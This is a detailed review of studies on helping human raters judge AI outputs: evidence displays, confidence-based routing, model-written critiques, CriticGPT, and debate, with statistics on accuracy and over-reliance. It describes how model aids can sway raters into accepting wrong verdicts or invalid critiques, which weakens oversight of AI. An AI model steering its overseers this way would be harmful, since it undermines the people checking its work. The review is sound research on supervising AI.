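All nine displays made raters slower than having no assistant. Raters took longest when they saw only search results, and quotes also added a lot of time. Showing the confidence score seemed to slow raters further, especially alongside the explanation. The bonus added about the same amount of time whatever raters saw.

Extra time can't be the whole reason quotes helped, because raters with only search results spent longer and didn't significantly improve. Haste doesn't easily explain why raters over-relied on full displays either, because they spent more time per sentence than unaided raters and still did worse where the assistant was wrong. They may have spent that time reading the assistant's argument instead of looking for evidence against it.

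Slower ratings also cost more for a developer who pays raters by the hour. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing raters quotes raised their accuracy on difficult sentences by six points, but they rated fewer sentences per hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the money could buy, such as another rater for each sentence.

### Practised raters

The advantage of quotes disappeared in a later round. Jain and colleagues opened four conditions to their whole pool of raters, including people who had worked on the earlier experiments and on other teams' factuality projects. This time raters judged all 1,918 sentences, but the accuracies below are for the same 280 low-confidence sentences.

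Without the assistant, individual accuracy on these sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the first round. Over all 1,918 sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Raters who saw quotes did no better than unaided raters, nor did raters who saw the full display without a confidence score. Raters who saw the full display with a confidence score were 70.0% accurate, significantly worse than unaided raters.

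The assistant hadn't changed, but following it could now lower raters' accuracy more. On the low-confidence sentences, where the assistant was 60.5% accurate, unaided raters beat it by about 7 points in the earlier round and by almost 14 in this one. If the display sways raters towards the assistant's verdicts about as much as before, they will abandon more correct judgments and fix fewer mistakes.

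A separate run with quotes, also open to experienced raters, supports the same conclusion. Individual accuracy was 75.1%, higher than the 73.3% in the first test of quotes but only one percentage point above what experienced raters later achieved unaided. Comparing that run with the earlier, less experienced unaided group would make the quotes seem responsible for some improvement that probably came from the raters' experience.

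Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to experience, which is plausible, but they didn't design the rounds to test this. Better raters may have been more likely to return. The researchers also used the same sentences throughout and let people join more than one condition, so some "unaided" raters might already have seen a sentence, perhaps with the assistant's quotes. That earlier exposure could raise their accuracy and hide a real benefit from the aid.

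Working with an AI doesn't always make people better at judging without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether headline-image pairs were real news or AI-made fakes. In some sessions they discussed each item with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during these sessions, but their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

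Bad advice can't easily explain the decline, because Rani and colleagues had already removed the items their system misjudged. People may have learned to wait for the chatbot's answer. But each person judged only four new items at a time without it, so some of the decline may be noise.

Jain and colleagues' raters practiced differently. They could research every sentence themselves, and their experience included both aided and unaided work. Their improvement therefore doesn't show that the assistant taught them anything. To find out, researchers would have to give some new raters weeks of practice with quotes and others the same amount without, then test both groups unaided on sentences they had never seen.

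## Asking raters only about the cases the model is unsure of

Even raters with a good aid may be less accurate than the AI rater. The developer could then simply keep the AI's labels.

This problem also occurs outside fact-checking. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments and found that people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Working together improved on the person's results when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI's results when the AI was better. An update by the same group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found that people with an AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

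Jain and colleagues had the same problem. Their AI assistant scored 87.7% over all 1,918 sentences, higher than both individual raters and their majority vote, which scored 80.6%. No aid helped people score higher than the AI when they rated every sentence.

### Keeping the labels the AI is sure of

Routing by confidence avoids the problem by giving people only the items the AI is unsure of. A developer picks a threshold T and keeps the AI's label wherever its confidence is above T. People label the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction or learning to defer.

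If s is the share of items that go to people, then

combined accuracy = AI's accuracy + s × (people's accuracy on those items − AI's accuracy on those items)

Raters can be less accurate than the AI overall and still raise the combined accuracy, as long as they are more accurate on the items they judge.

With T at 0.62, 280 of Jain and colleagues' sentences (14.6%) went to people. On these, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Because this 10.8-point difference applies to only 14.6% of the sentences, it raises the accuracy of the combined labels by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. Both differences were statistically significant.

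The gain is about 30 more correct labels. If the 280 sentences got the average 5.5 ratings each, each extra correct label took roughly 50 ratings. But having people rate everything would have taken nearly seven times as many ratings and produced worse labels than the AI's.

Routing also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences above the confidence threshold, where the rule keeps the AI's label, so even perfect raters would have brought the combined accuracy to only about 93.5%.

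Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. They acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. The exact choice doesn't seem critical, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. New ratings in a later round confirmed the gain at 0.62, but they covered the same sentences with the same AI labels. A proper test would need new sentences, because the gain may depend partly on which of these the AI happened to get wrong.

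### Adding evidence to the routed sentences

Jain and colleagues then tested routing with raters who saw search results and quotes, the display that had done best in their earlier comparison. Combined accuracy at the same threshold rose to 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided raters (p = .001).

Some of that improvement may come from practice, because the aided group included people from earlier experiments, while the unaided ratings came from the first round. The significance test can't determine whether it did, because it shows only that the second set of labels was better.

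The later round is a fairer comparison because both groups came from the same, more practised pool. Combined labels reached 90.3% without an aid and 90.5% with evidence, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918. So nearly all of the improvement over the AI in that round came from routing rather than from evidence.

Evidence may still help people who are new to the task. In the comparison of displays, it raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by six points. These sentences are 14.6% of the set, so that increase amounts to about 0.9 points overall, less than half of the two-point gain.

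### Votes and shared mistakes

Much of the 91.3% comes from voting. Individual raters with evidence were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, but their majority vote was right on 84.5%.

With five raters who are each right 75% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time if they erred independently, and 75% if they always made the same mistakes. The actual accuracy of the majority vote is nearly two thirds of the way from 75% to 90%, so raters who saw the same quotes still made many of their mistakes separately. They would share some mistakes even without any aid, because a few sentences are hard for everyone.

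Checking whether shared quotes made raters' mistakes more alike requires an unaided group with similar experience and as many votes, which the later round has. The combined figures imply that voting raised accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74% to about 78% without an aid, and from about 75% to about 80% with evidence. The gain was roughly the same in both groups, so there is no sign that the quotes made raters' mistakes more alike.

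Both gains are much smaller than the earlier jump to 84.5%, possibly because the later round had only 3.6 ratings per sentence. Unequal numbers of voters can badly distort a comparison between groups. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that leftover data had given their unaided group more than seven answers per question on one dataset, while the aided groups had about three. The extra answers made the unaided group look better and reversed the apparent effect of the aids, so the researchers removed them.

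Jain and colleagues compared the 89.3% and 91.3% figures using equal numbers of votes. But they give the first round's majority-vote accuracy on all the sentences as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another, without explaining the difference. If the higher figure is right, unaided voters were more accurate than the main comparison suggests.

### A wider range of questions

Xu and colleagues tested routing on their much more varied set of 1,886 questions. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. They used its most common answer as the AI's answer and the average confidence it stated for that answer, after a statistical correction, as the confidence score. They set their thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest, which Jain and colleagues had not done.

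The routing test excluded one set of factual questions because the model already got 98.3% of them right. On the remaining 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9% and people's majority vote scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, or about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether routing helped.

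People were right and the model was wrong on 85 questions, so a router that always picked the right source would have reached 77.8%. The actual rule sent only 9 of those 85 questions to people.

The model's confidence explains why.

| Who was right | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|
| Both | 81% |
| Only the model | 77% |
| Only people | 65% |
| Neither | 52% |

The model was least confident about the questions that people also got wrong. A lower threshold misses most of the useful cases, and a higher one brings in many questions that people answer worse than the model. Even the best single threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have added only 0.6 points.

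The deception questions were the worst case. They made up 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right, but the model was about as confident in its wrong answers to deception questions as in its right ones, so no confidence threshold can separate the two.

### Why routing did better on factual questions

One part of Xu and colleagues' data, FACTS Search, looks much more like the earlier study. It is a set of factual questions that usually take a web search to answer, such as naming the oldest film that the actress Catherine Deneuve produced. The table compares the results for these questions with those for all of Xu and colleagues' questions and for Jain and colleagues' sentences. The figures for people are majority votes made without an aid.

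| | Jain's sentences | All of Xu's questions | FACTS Search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 69.4% |
| Combined | 89.3% | 69.3% | 88.3% |
| AI, where least confident | 60.5% | 37.7% | 30% |
| People, where the AI was least confident | 71.3% | 35.2% | 45% |

The last two rows largely explain the results. In both sets of factual items, people did better than the AI where it was unsure, and routing added about 1.6 points. Across all of Xu and colleagues' questions, people did slightly worse than the AI where it was unsure, so routing could add almost nothing. The FACTS Search figures are fragile because the gain is three questions out of 180 and the low-confidence figures cover only 20.

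A rater with a search engine can often settle a factual question that the model got wrong. The FACTS Search questions that only people answered correctly needed one simple search, while those that only the model got right required chaining several facts. A search engine helps an untrained person much less with graduate-level chemistry, and when the model is unsure about a question in that field, the person usually can't settle it.

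### Aids for the uncertain cases

When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to the 122 low-confidence questions, people adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was right and 61% when it was wrong. When the model's answer was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, compared with 29% for those who didn't.

The suggestions also seem to have made people's mistakes more alike. Majority voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% without suggestions, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% with them. On the 20 low-confidence FACTS Search questions, suggestions raised individual accuracy from 31.7% to 36.7% but lowered majority-vote accuracy from 45% to 30%. The samples are small, but the results suggest that proposed answers can eliminate the benefit of voting, which Jain and colleagues' quotes did not appear to do.

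The other aid, which split a question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to people, did better on these 20 questions. Its final answer was right on 11, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the AI. The method suits chained questions because a person can look up each missing fact separately, and nearly half of the smaller questions went to people.

Routing then lost most of this gain. The fitted rule selected either the AI's original answer or the one produced with people's help, and was right on only 7 of the 20. It must have overridden at least four correct answers. An aid can therefore improve people's answers without improving the combined labels, if the rule doesn't select those answers.

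### Newer models

Shi and colleagues repeated the exercise with two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Unaided people's votes were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet was right on 65.3%, while a perfect router would have reached 78%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, statistical correction and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

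Routing again did best on FACTS Search, but only with the weaker model, Sonnet. On the 240 test questions, people scored 80.4% and Sonnet 81.2%, and routing between them reached 86.2%. Gemini scored 89.2% by itself, and adding people raised that by 0.4 points at most, so the gain from routing can disappear when a better model comes out. A developer with access to both models would have done better to use Gemini alone than to combine Sonnet with people.

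Aids lowered raters' scores on these questions. People who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet scored 53.3%, and those who worked through smaller questions with Gemini scored 76.7%, so the gain that Xu and colleagues saw from working through smaller questions didn't recur. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Three raters started from different facts that the model had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director, although the model's own final answer was correct.

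These comparisons exaggerate how much a good aid would hurt accuracy. The models had web search when they answered FACTS Search questions alone but not when they assisted people. Shi and colleagues also have no record of assigning raters to the groups at random. Still, the pattern holds across all the questions. When Sonnet's answer was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with its suggestions. For routing to work, people must disagree with the model in those cases.

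### Sending uncertain cases to another model

A developer could also send uncertain cases to a second AI. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cheap AI judge that keeps its confident decisions and passes the rest to a stronger model, whose decision is final. This avoids paying for human ratings, but the two models may make the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet and Gemini tended to be right and wrong on the same questions more than either model and people did (a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.41). A perfect router between the two models would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, compared with 78% to 79% for one between people and either model.

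*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that the AI judge search the web when it is unsure about a factual answer and flag the case for human review only if it remains unsure afterwards. This would spare people the questions that are easy to look up, but those were the FACTS Search questions on which people most often corrected the model in Xu and colleagues' study. A rater's own search may not settle the remaining cases either.

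## Model-written critiques of summaries

A model can also name a specific flaw in a response and leave the rater to check it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI introduced this kind of aid in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They wanted a way to rate answers that people struggle to evaluate, and assumed that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. For example, a rater who reads that a summary names the wrong parent only has to look up the parent.

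Researchers tested model-written critiques on summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One passage described a quiet king who does everything himself and turns out to be Steve, from the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

### How OpenAI trained the critique model

Saunders and colleagues collected training examples from paid contractors in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote questions about passages and answered them with short summaries, and the researchers trained a model to do the same. In the second, contractors criticized and corrected the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model on all the examples so far. In the third, contractors marked which of the new model's critiques were valid and helpful. The final training data for summaries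 included about 15,000 human criticisms and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness.

The finished model could write summaries and critiques, and could estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw or that a critique was helpful. The researchers made it write a critique even when the summary was perfect, so some of its critiques were bound to be wrong.

Saunders and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the contractors. They didn't use reinforcement learning, so the training didn't reward critiques for persuading raters.

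### Finding a planted flaw

The experiment used passages of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and three summaries for each question. The model wrote one summary, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a serious flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six raters who hadn't seen the passage each judged one summary, so that every summary had one rater with critiques and one without. Raters listed every flaw they could find and scored the summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

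Aided raters saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it.

Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about two and a half times its own standard error. This is good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but raters with critiques still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

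One flawed summary contained the claim that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents crimes by judges, which the passage didn't support. The unaided rater complained about two omissions but missed the false statement. The aided rater adopted a critique that pointed out the error.

Without any aid, Krishna and colleagues' raters did much better, catching at least about 86% of the altered clauses. But they judged one clause at a time, while Saunders and colleagues' raters had to search a whole summary for a flaw its writer had tried to hide. Saunders and colleagues' raters also had to name the planted flaw, and objecting only to something else counted as a miss, which is a stricter test than marking a summary as wrong.

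Raters found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries when they had critiques and 54% when they didn't, and the average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 with critiques. Raters with critiques took a little longer because they listed more flaws, at about a minute per extra flaw.

### How raters used the critiques

Most of the flaws that aided raters listed came from the model's critiques, and raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They may have accepted critiques without thinking for themselves, or the critiques may have been correct and needed no editing. Raters were selective about which critiques they used. On the summaries with planted flaws, they saw up to eight critiques per summary but listed fewer than 1.5 flaws on average, including those they found themselves.

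The critiques seem to have replaced some of the raters' own work. Aided raters listed about 50% more flaws than unaided raters, but they took about as many from the model as unaided raters listed in total. They therefore wrote only about half as many criticisms of their own. Some of the critiques they adopted probably described flaws they would have found anyway.

A randomly chosen example in the paper shows how giving raters critiques can go wrong. The model had summarized a story in which the narrator finds a co-worker dead. The unaided rater noticed that the summary had the narrator walking to the scene instead of running, and gave the summary a 4. The aided rater adopted a critique that the summary included "extraneous information not useful for the task" and gave it a 6. The model had given that critique a helpfulness score of only 0.16.

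### False alarms

Raters shown critiques may have criticized more of the model's summaries because the critiques revealed real flaws or because the raters accepted bad critiques. The researchers had no gold labels to distinguish these explanations. As a partial check, they asked the people who had written the flawed summaries to judge whether each criticism of those summaries was valid. The writers accepted 71% of the criticisms from aided raters and 73% of those from unaided raters.

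Aided raters made many more criticisms, so critiques may have done more harm than that suggests. Saunders and colleagues don't report how many of those criticisms were invalid, so the last two rows of this table are calculated from the first two.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
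| All criticisms per summary | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Raters made about one extra invalid criticism for every two extra valid ones. That ratio may be acceptable if someone reviews the criticisms afterwards, but less so if they go straight into training.

Every summary in this check had a planted flaw, so 0.23 and 0.39 are not false-alarm rates. If a summary were flawless, all the critiques would be wrong, and a rater who adopted any of them would raise a false alarm. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens. The honest human summaries can't be used to estimate this, because some of them had mistakes too. One said that two golf-course workers were at a "court". The unaided rater gave it a perfect 7, while the aided rater adopted a critique about the mistake and gave it a 5.

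The writers knew the passages well, but they weren't neutral judges, since they may have been reluctant to accept flaws they hadn't planted. The number of valid criticisms that the researchers counted as novel rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, which is within the margin of error.

### Omissions and factual errors

Most of the extra criticisms were about things the summaries had left out. Criticisms of inaccuracy increased only modestly, and minor flaws had the largest increase of any severity level. The 50% increase is therefore an overestimate of how much critiques would help someone who rates only factual accuracy.

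For example, a contractor's honest summary described asynchronous programming as one method Python uses to run several tasks at once. Neither rater found anything false in the summary, but the unaided rater scored it 7 and the aided rater scored it 5. The aided rater had adopted a critique that the summary should explain how the method works, and called the omission a major flaw.

Saunders and colleagues asked for planted flaws of two kinds, statements that contradict the passage and omissions of important details, and the 45% and 27% figures combine them. The scores are also a rough guide to accuracy. One aided rater correctly marked a critical error about whether soldiers had taken a girl's father or her mother, but still gave the summary 7 out of 7.

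### Comparing two summaries

Developers often have raters choose the better of two responses, and Saunders and colleagues first tried critiques on that task. They tested whether critiques helped a single rater match a reference set by the votes of five unaided raters. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The model's critiques made raters faster, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers gave up on comparisons because detecting an effect took so much labeling. They switched to having raters find flaws, where they expected the benefit of critiques to be easiest to measure.

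The positive results therefore come from a task that suits critiques unusually well, since a rater who has to list flaws can copy them from the critique. A rater choosing between summaries must also decide how much each flaw matters.

Using the unaided raters' vote as the reference may have hidden some of the benefit of the model's critiques. If most unaided raters miss a flaw, their vote may favor the worse summary, and an aided rater who spots the flaw will seem wrong. But human critiques did show a benefit against the same reference, so the model's critiques were probably not as good. In a separate test, raters also found human critiques helpful considerably more often than the model's.

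Raters agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, and about as often on which of two summaries was better. This also weakens the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than summaries.

An earlier version of the flaw-finding experiment varied the number of critiques.

| Critiques shown | Flaws listed per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
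| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Raters listed more flaws when they saw more critiques. Without a check on validity, these figures don't show whether the second four critiques revealed real flaws or just gave raters more chances to accept a bad one.

The researchers also tried adding quotes to support each critique. This saved raters a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest strings of text that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

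### Flaws a model can detect but not state

A critique can help only with flaws that the model can describe. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their model could often detect a poor summary without being able to describe its flaws. To measure this gap, they used different methods of having the model choose between two of its own summaries.

To measure detection, the researchers chose the summary that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. To measure critiques, they had the model write a critique of each summary, asked a person whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and chose the summary with the less serious flaw. Raters then judged the quality of the chosen summaries. If the model could describe every flaw it detected, choosing by critique should work at least as well as choosing by detection, especially since a person checks the critiques.

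Choosing summaries by the model's probability worked better. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault. But they were also better at detecting poor summaries, so the gap between the two abilities stayed about the same. When a person reviewed eight critiques of each summary, the choices improved but still seemed worse than those based on the model's probability.

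The researchers also had the model pick the honest summary from the pairs of honest and deliberately flawed ones, using either the probability it assigned to a summary being flawed or the helpfulness score of its best critique. Picking by critique score worked better as the model wrote more critiques, but it never matched picking by probability and seemed to be leveling off.

The probability can be useful even if the model has not detected specific flaws that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might have learned to recognize the writing style of a contractor who makes more mistakes. It could then predict that the contractor's work is flawed without identifying a particular flaw. Raters also supplied the quality judgments in the first test, and the main experiment showed that they miss many flaws.

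The gap between critique and detection also depends on the task. Critiques did worse than detection on a logic puzzle but better on addition and on a reading test, perhaps because the method let the model try out a critique and have it checked. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that critiques of code caught about 54% of the planted bugs that a separate detection model was most confidently wrong about.

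Because of this gap, the critiques shown to raters may leave out the flaw the model detected. A developer could also show raters the probability, but it wouldn't help them locate the flaw, and it would act much like the verdicts that Jain and colleagues' raters relied on too much.

### Suggested errors in story summaries

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) measured how often critiques lead raters to reject a correct summary, which Saunders and colleagues couldn't do. They collected 96 AI summaries of short stories from Reddit, which were usually less than a page long. GPT-4 suggested several possible errors in every summary. Three freelancers wrote down why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion, then judged whether the summary was faithful to the story.

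Three other freelancers had judged the summaries sentence by sentence without suggestions. Three of the researchers had also judged them and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers combined the errors each of the three groups had marked into gold labels, after removing those the aided group had marked by mistake. By these labels, 60 summaries were unfaithful and 36 were faithful. The table's detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's figures. Hard cases are the 40 unfaithful summaries that at least one group missed.

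| | Detection rate | Hard cases caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 58% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Researchers, after discussion | 72% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 83% | 75% | 42% |

The first two groups' false-alarm rates had to be zero, because the researchers counted a summary as unfaithful whenever either group did. The 42% is a meaningful result, since the aided freelancers rejected about 15 of the 36 faithful summaries.

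Subbiah and colleagues write that these freelancers were "highly influenced by the model suggestions", even though they had to give a reason each time. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father, and the narrator suffers from the curse too. GPT-4 suggested it was wrong to call the narrator a victim. The freelancers agreed, reasoning that the father was the target, but the researchers later overruled them.

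The suggestions also revealed real errors in six summaries that both other groups had passed. One summary said that a man rejects a woman and calls her a Karen, but in the story his husband insults her. Subbiah and colleagues recommend suggestions when it is important to find as many errors as possible, with a second check to remove false errors.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the suggestions, because the aided freelancers were different people and judged whole summaries instead of sentences. The choice of raters can greatly affect the results. In a preliminary test, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, labeled 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for freelancers from Upwork, which supplied the raters for the rest of the study.

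Agreement between raters was again a poor guide to how many errors they caught. The unaided freelancers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 on individual sentences but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The aided group missed 10 of the 60, although its kappa on whole summaries was only 0.23.

Suggested errors don't always sway people this much. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had a program mark likely errors in translations before raters saw them. Raters took 31 seconds per error instead of 71, their ratings were about as good, and the researchers found little automation bias. The marks came without arguments, which may have made them easier to reject.

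### Critiques of critiques, and replies to them

If raters accept bad critiques, a second round of critiques might help them. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using multiple-choice questions from a maths exam and an English reading test. Their 32 raters answered questions without help, with two AI answers, or with two AI answers and two AI critiques of them. The table shows the share of questions they got right.

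| | Alone | With two AI answers | With answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Reading, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Reading, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

In the study by Wen, Lou and colleagues, most of the improvement in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 points. Each test appears to have had 64 questions, which gives each difference a standard error of 8 or 9 points. A further layer, in which the model criticized its own critiques, lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. The researchers nonetheless conclude that layers of critiques let people supervise a model that outperforms them.

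The researchers also had people write the answers and critiques. On two reading tests, raters who saw critiques scored 60.9% and 84.4%, compared with 58.1% and 78.7% for those who saw only answers. But majority votes among raters who saw only answers did about as well as critiques for the same total effort, scoring 60.8% and 84.4%.

Another option is to let a second model reply to the criticism. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject was true, both before and after they read arguments by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When two copies of the model defended opposite statements over three rounds, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement and answered the person's questions, accuracy went from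 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

This suggests that people judge a criticism better when they can read a reply to it, although Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing two opposed fact-checks. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. Its final accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than the other group's, which is only slightly more than one standard error if the groups had 92 and 80 people, as the percentages suggest. In addition, Carro and colleagues' participants judged arguments about general scientific topics, whereas someone rating summaries can settle many disputes by reading the passage being summarized.

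## CriticGPT: critiques of code and of answers rated flawless

Saunders and colleagues' critique model learned only by imitating people. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, rewarded a model for writing critiques that people rated highly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes this model, CriticGPT, which belongs to the now outdated GPT-4 generation. Most of the paper's experiments concern errors in computer code, but one used mostly non-code answers, which are closer to what raters see when they judge factual accuracy.

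### Training on planted bugs

Contractors took Python code that ChatGPT had written and added a subtle bug. In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate lists. The edited version created one list and returned it several times, so a change to one copy appeared in all of them. The contractors then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They also had to check that an existing critique model missed the bug in at least one of three tries, although the researchers didn't enforce this strictly.

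Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the edited code: three by models and the description they had just written. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several points, such as whether it mentioned the planted bug and whether it missed any other serious problem. They also rated whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick, a complaint too minor to matter, such as one about an undescriptive function name. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on the contractors' overall ratings, then used that model to train CriticGPT.

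Planting a bug gives the contractor a known error to check critiques against. Someone judging a critique of unedited code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, and may not notice what the critique leaves out. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

But the bugs people plant differ from the ones models produce by accident, so the researchers also tested CriticGPT on real ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier rater had pointed out. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on the real mistakes. The real mistakes are still a biased sample, because they exclude the errors the earlier rater missed, which are the ones raters most need help finding.

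### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. CriticGPT writes a critique by quoting part of the answer and commenting on it, then moving to another part. The procedure forces it to quote further passages, which makes it comment on them. After sampling 28 critiques of an answer, the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

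reward model's score + b × number of quoted passages

where b is a bonus for length that the researchers can change. Suppose one critique scores 1.2 and quotes two passages, while another scores 0.9 and quotes five. With b at 0.05, the short critique wins by 1.30 to 1.15. With b at 0.2, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers' usual setting produced about four quoted passages per critique.

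They don't know which setting would be best for collecting ratings. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

A later OpenAI team chose to show people fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer for working programmers. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

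p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

Here p is the chance that the comment is right, S is what fixing the bug saves, V is the effort of checking the comment, and F is the damage from a false alarm. If fixing a real bug saves an hour, checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the comment is worth showing when p is above 37.5%.

Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for automatic checks during training, accepting false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. A critique shown to a rater falls between these cases. The rater can reject a bad comment, but if they accept it, the false alarm goes into the training data.

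A better critic can also catch more critical problems while raising fewer false alarms, as Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer did when they let it read the whole code base and run code. They write that CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

### Editing a pre-filled critique

To test how people worked with CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors write critiques of code with known bugs. The contractors, who came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Some started with a blank form, while others started with CriticGPT's critique filled in and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own.

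Other contractors then judged the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, though they did see a description of the known bug. The researchers plotted the results without printing the values, but the order is clear. Contractors with a pre-filled critique were much more thorough than those without one, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. Unaided contractors had the lowest rate of invented bugs and nitpicks, CriticGPT alone had a much higher rate, and aided contractors were in between.

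People seem to have contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. They often left comments unchanged or removed them, but edited or added comments less often. Their deletions reduced the number of bad comments without making the critiques noticeably less thorough, so they could tell good comments from bad ones to some extent.

The form made comments easy to accept, though, because they stayed in place unless the contractor removed them, whereas Saunders and colleagues' raters had to click to adopt a critique. The contractors may have kept some comments without checking them. An experiment could test this by giving some raters the same comments in a list with none selected in advance.

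The rates of invented bugs also depend on the number of comments in each critique, because they count critiques with at least one invented bug. If each comment had a 10% chance of being invented, 19% of critiques with two comments would contain an invented bug, compared with 34% of critiques with four. Unaided contractors wrote fewer comments, which could explain part of their lower rate. All the true rates may also be higher, since the contractors who judged the critiques could have mistaken some invented bugs for real ones.

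McAleese and colleagues think unaided contractors missed bugs mostly because they wrote short reviews, then because they didn't know particular Python libraries, and then because some bugs were hard. *CriticEval* (2024), a test of models as critics, similarly found that human critiques were shorter and less comprehensive than GPT-4's but contained far fewer mistakes.

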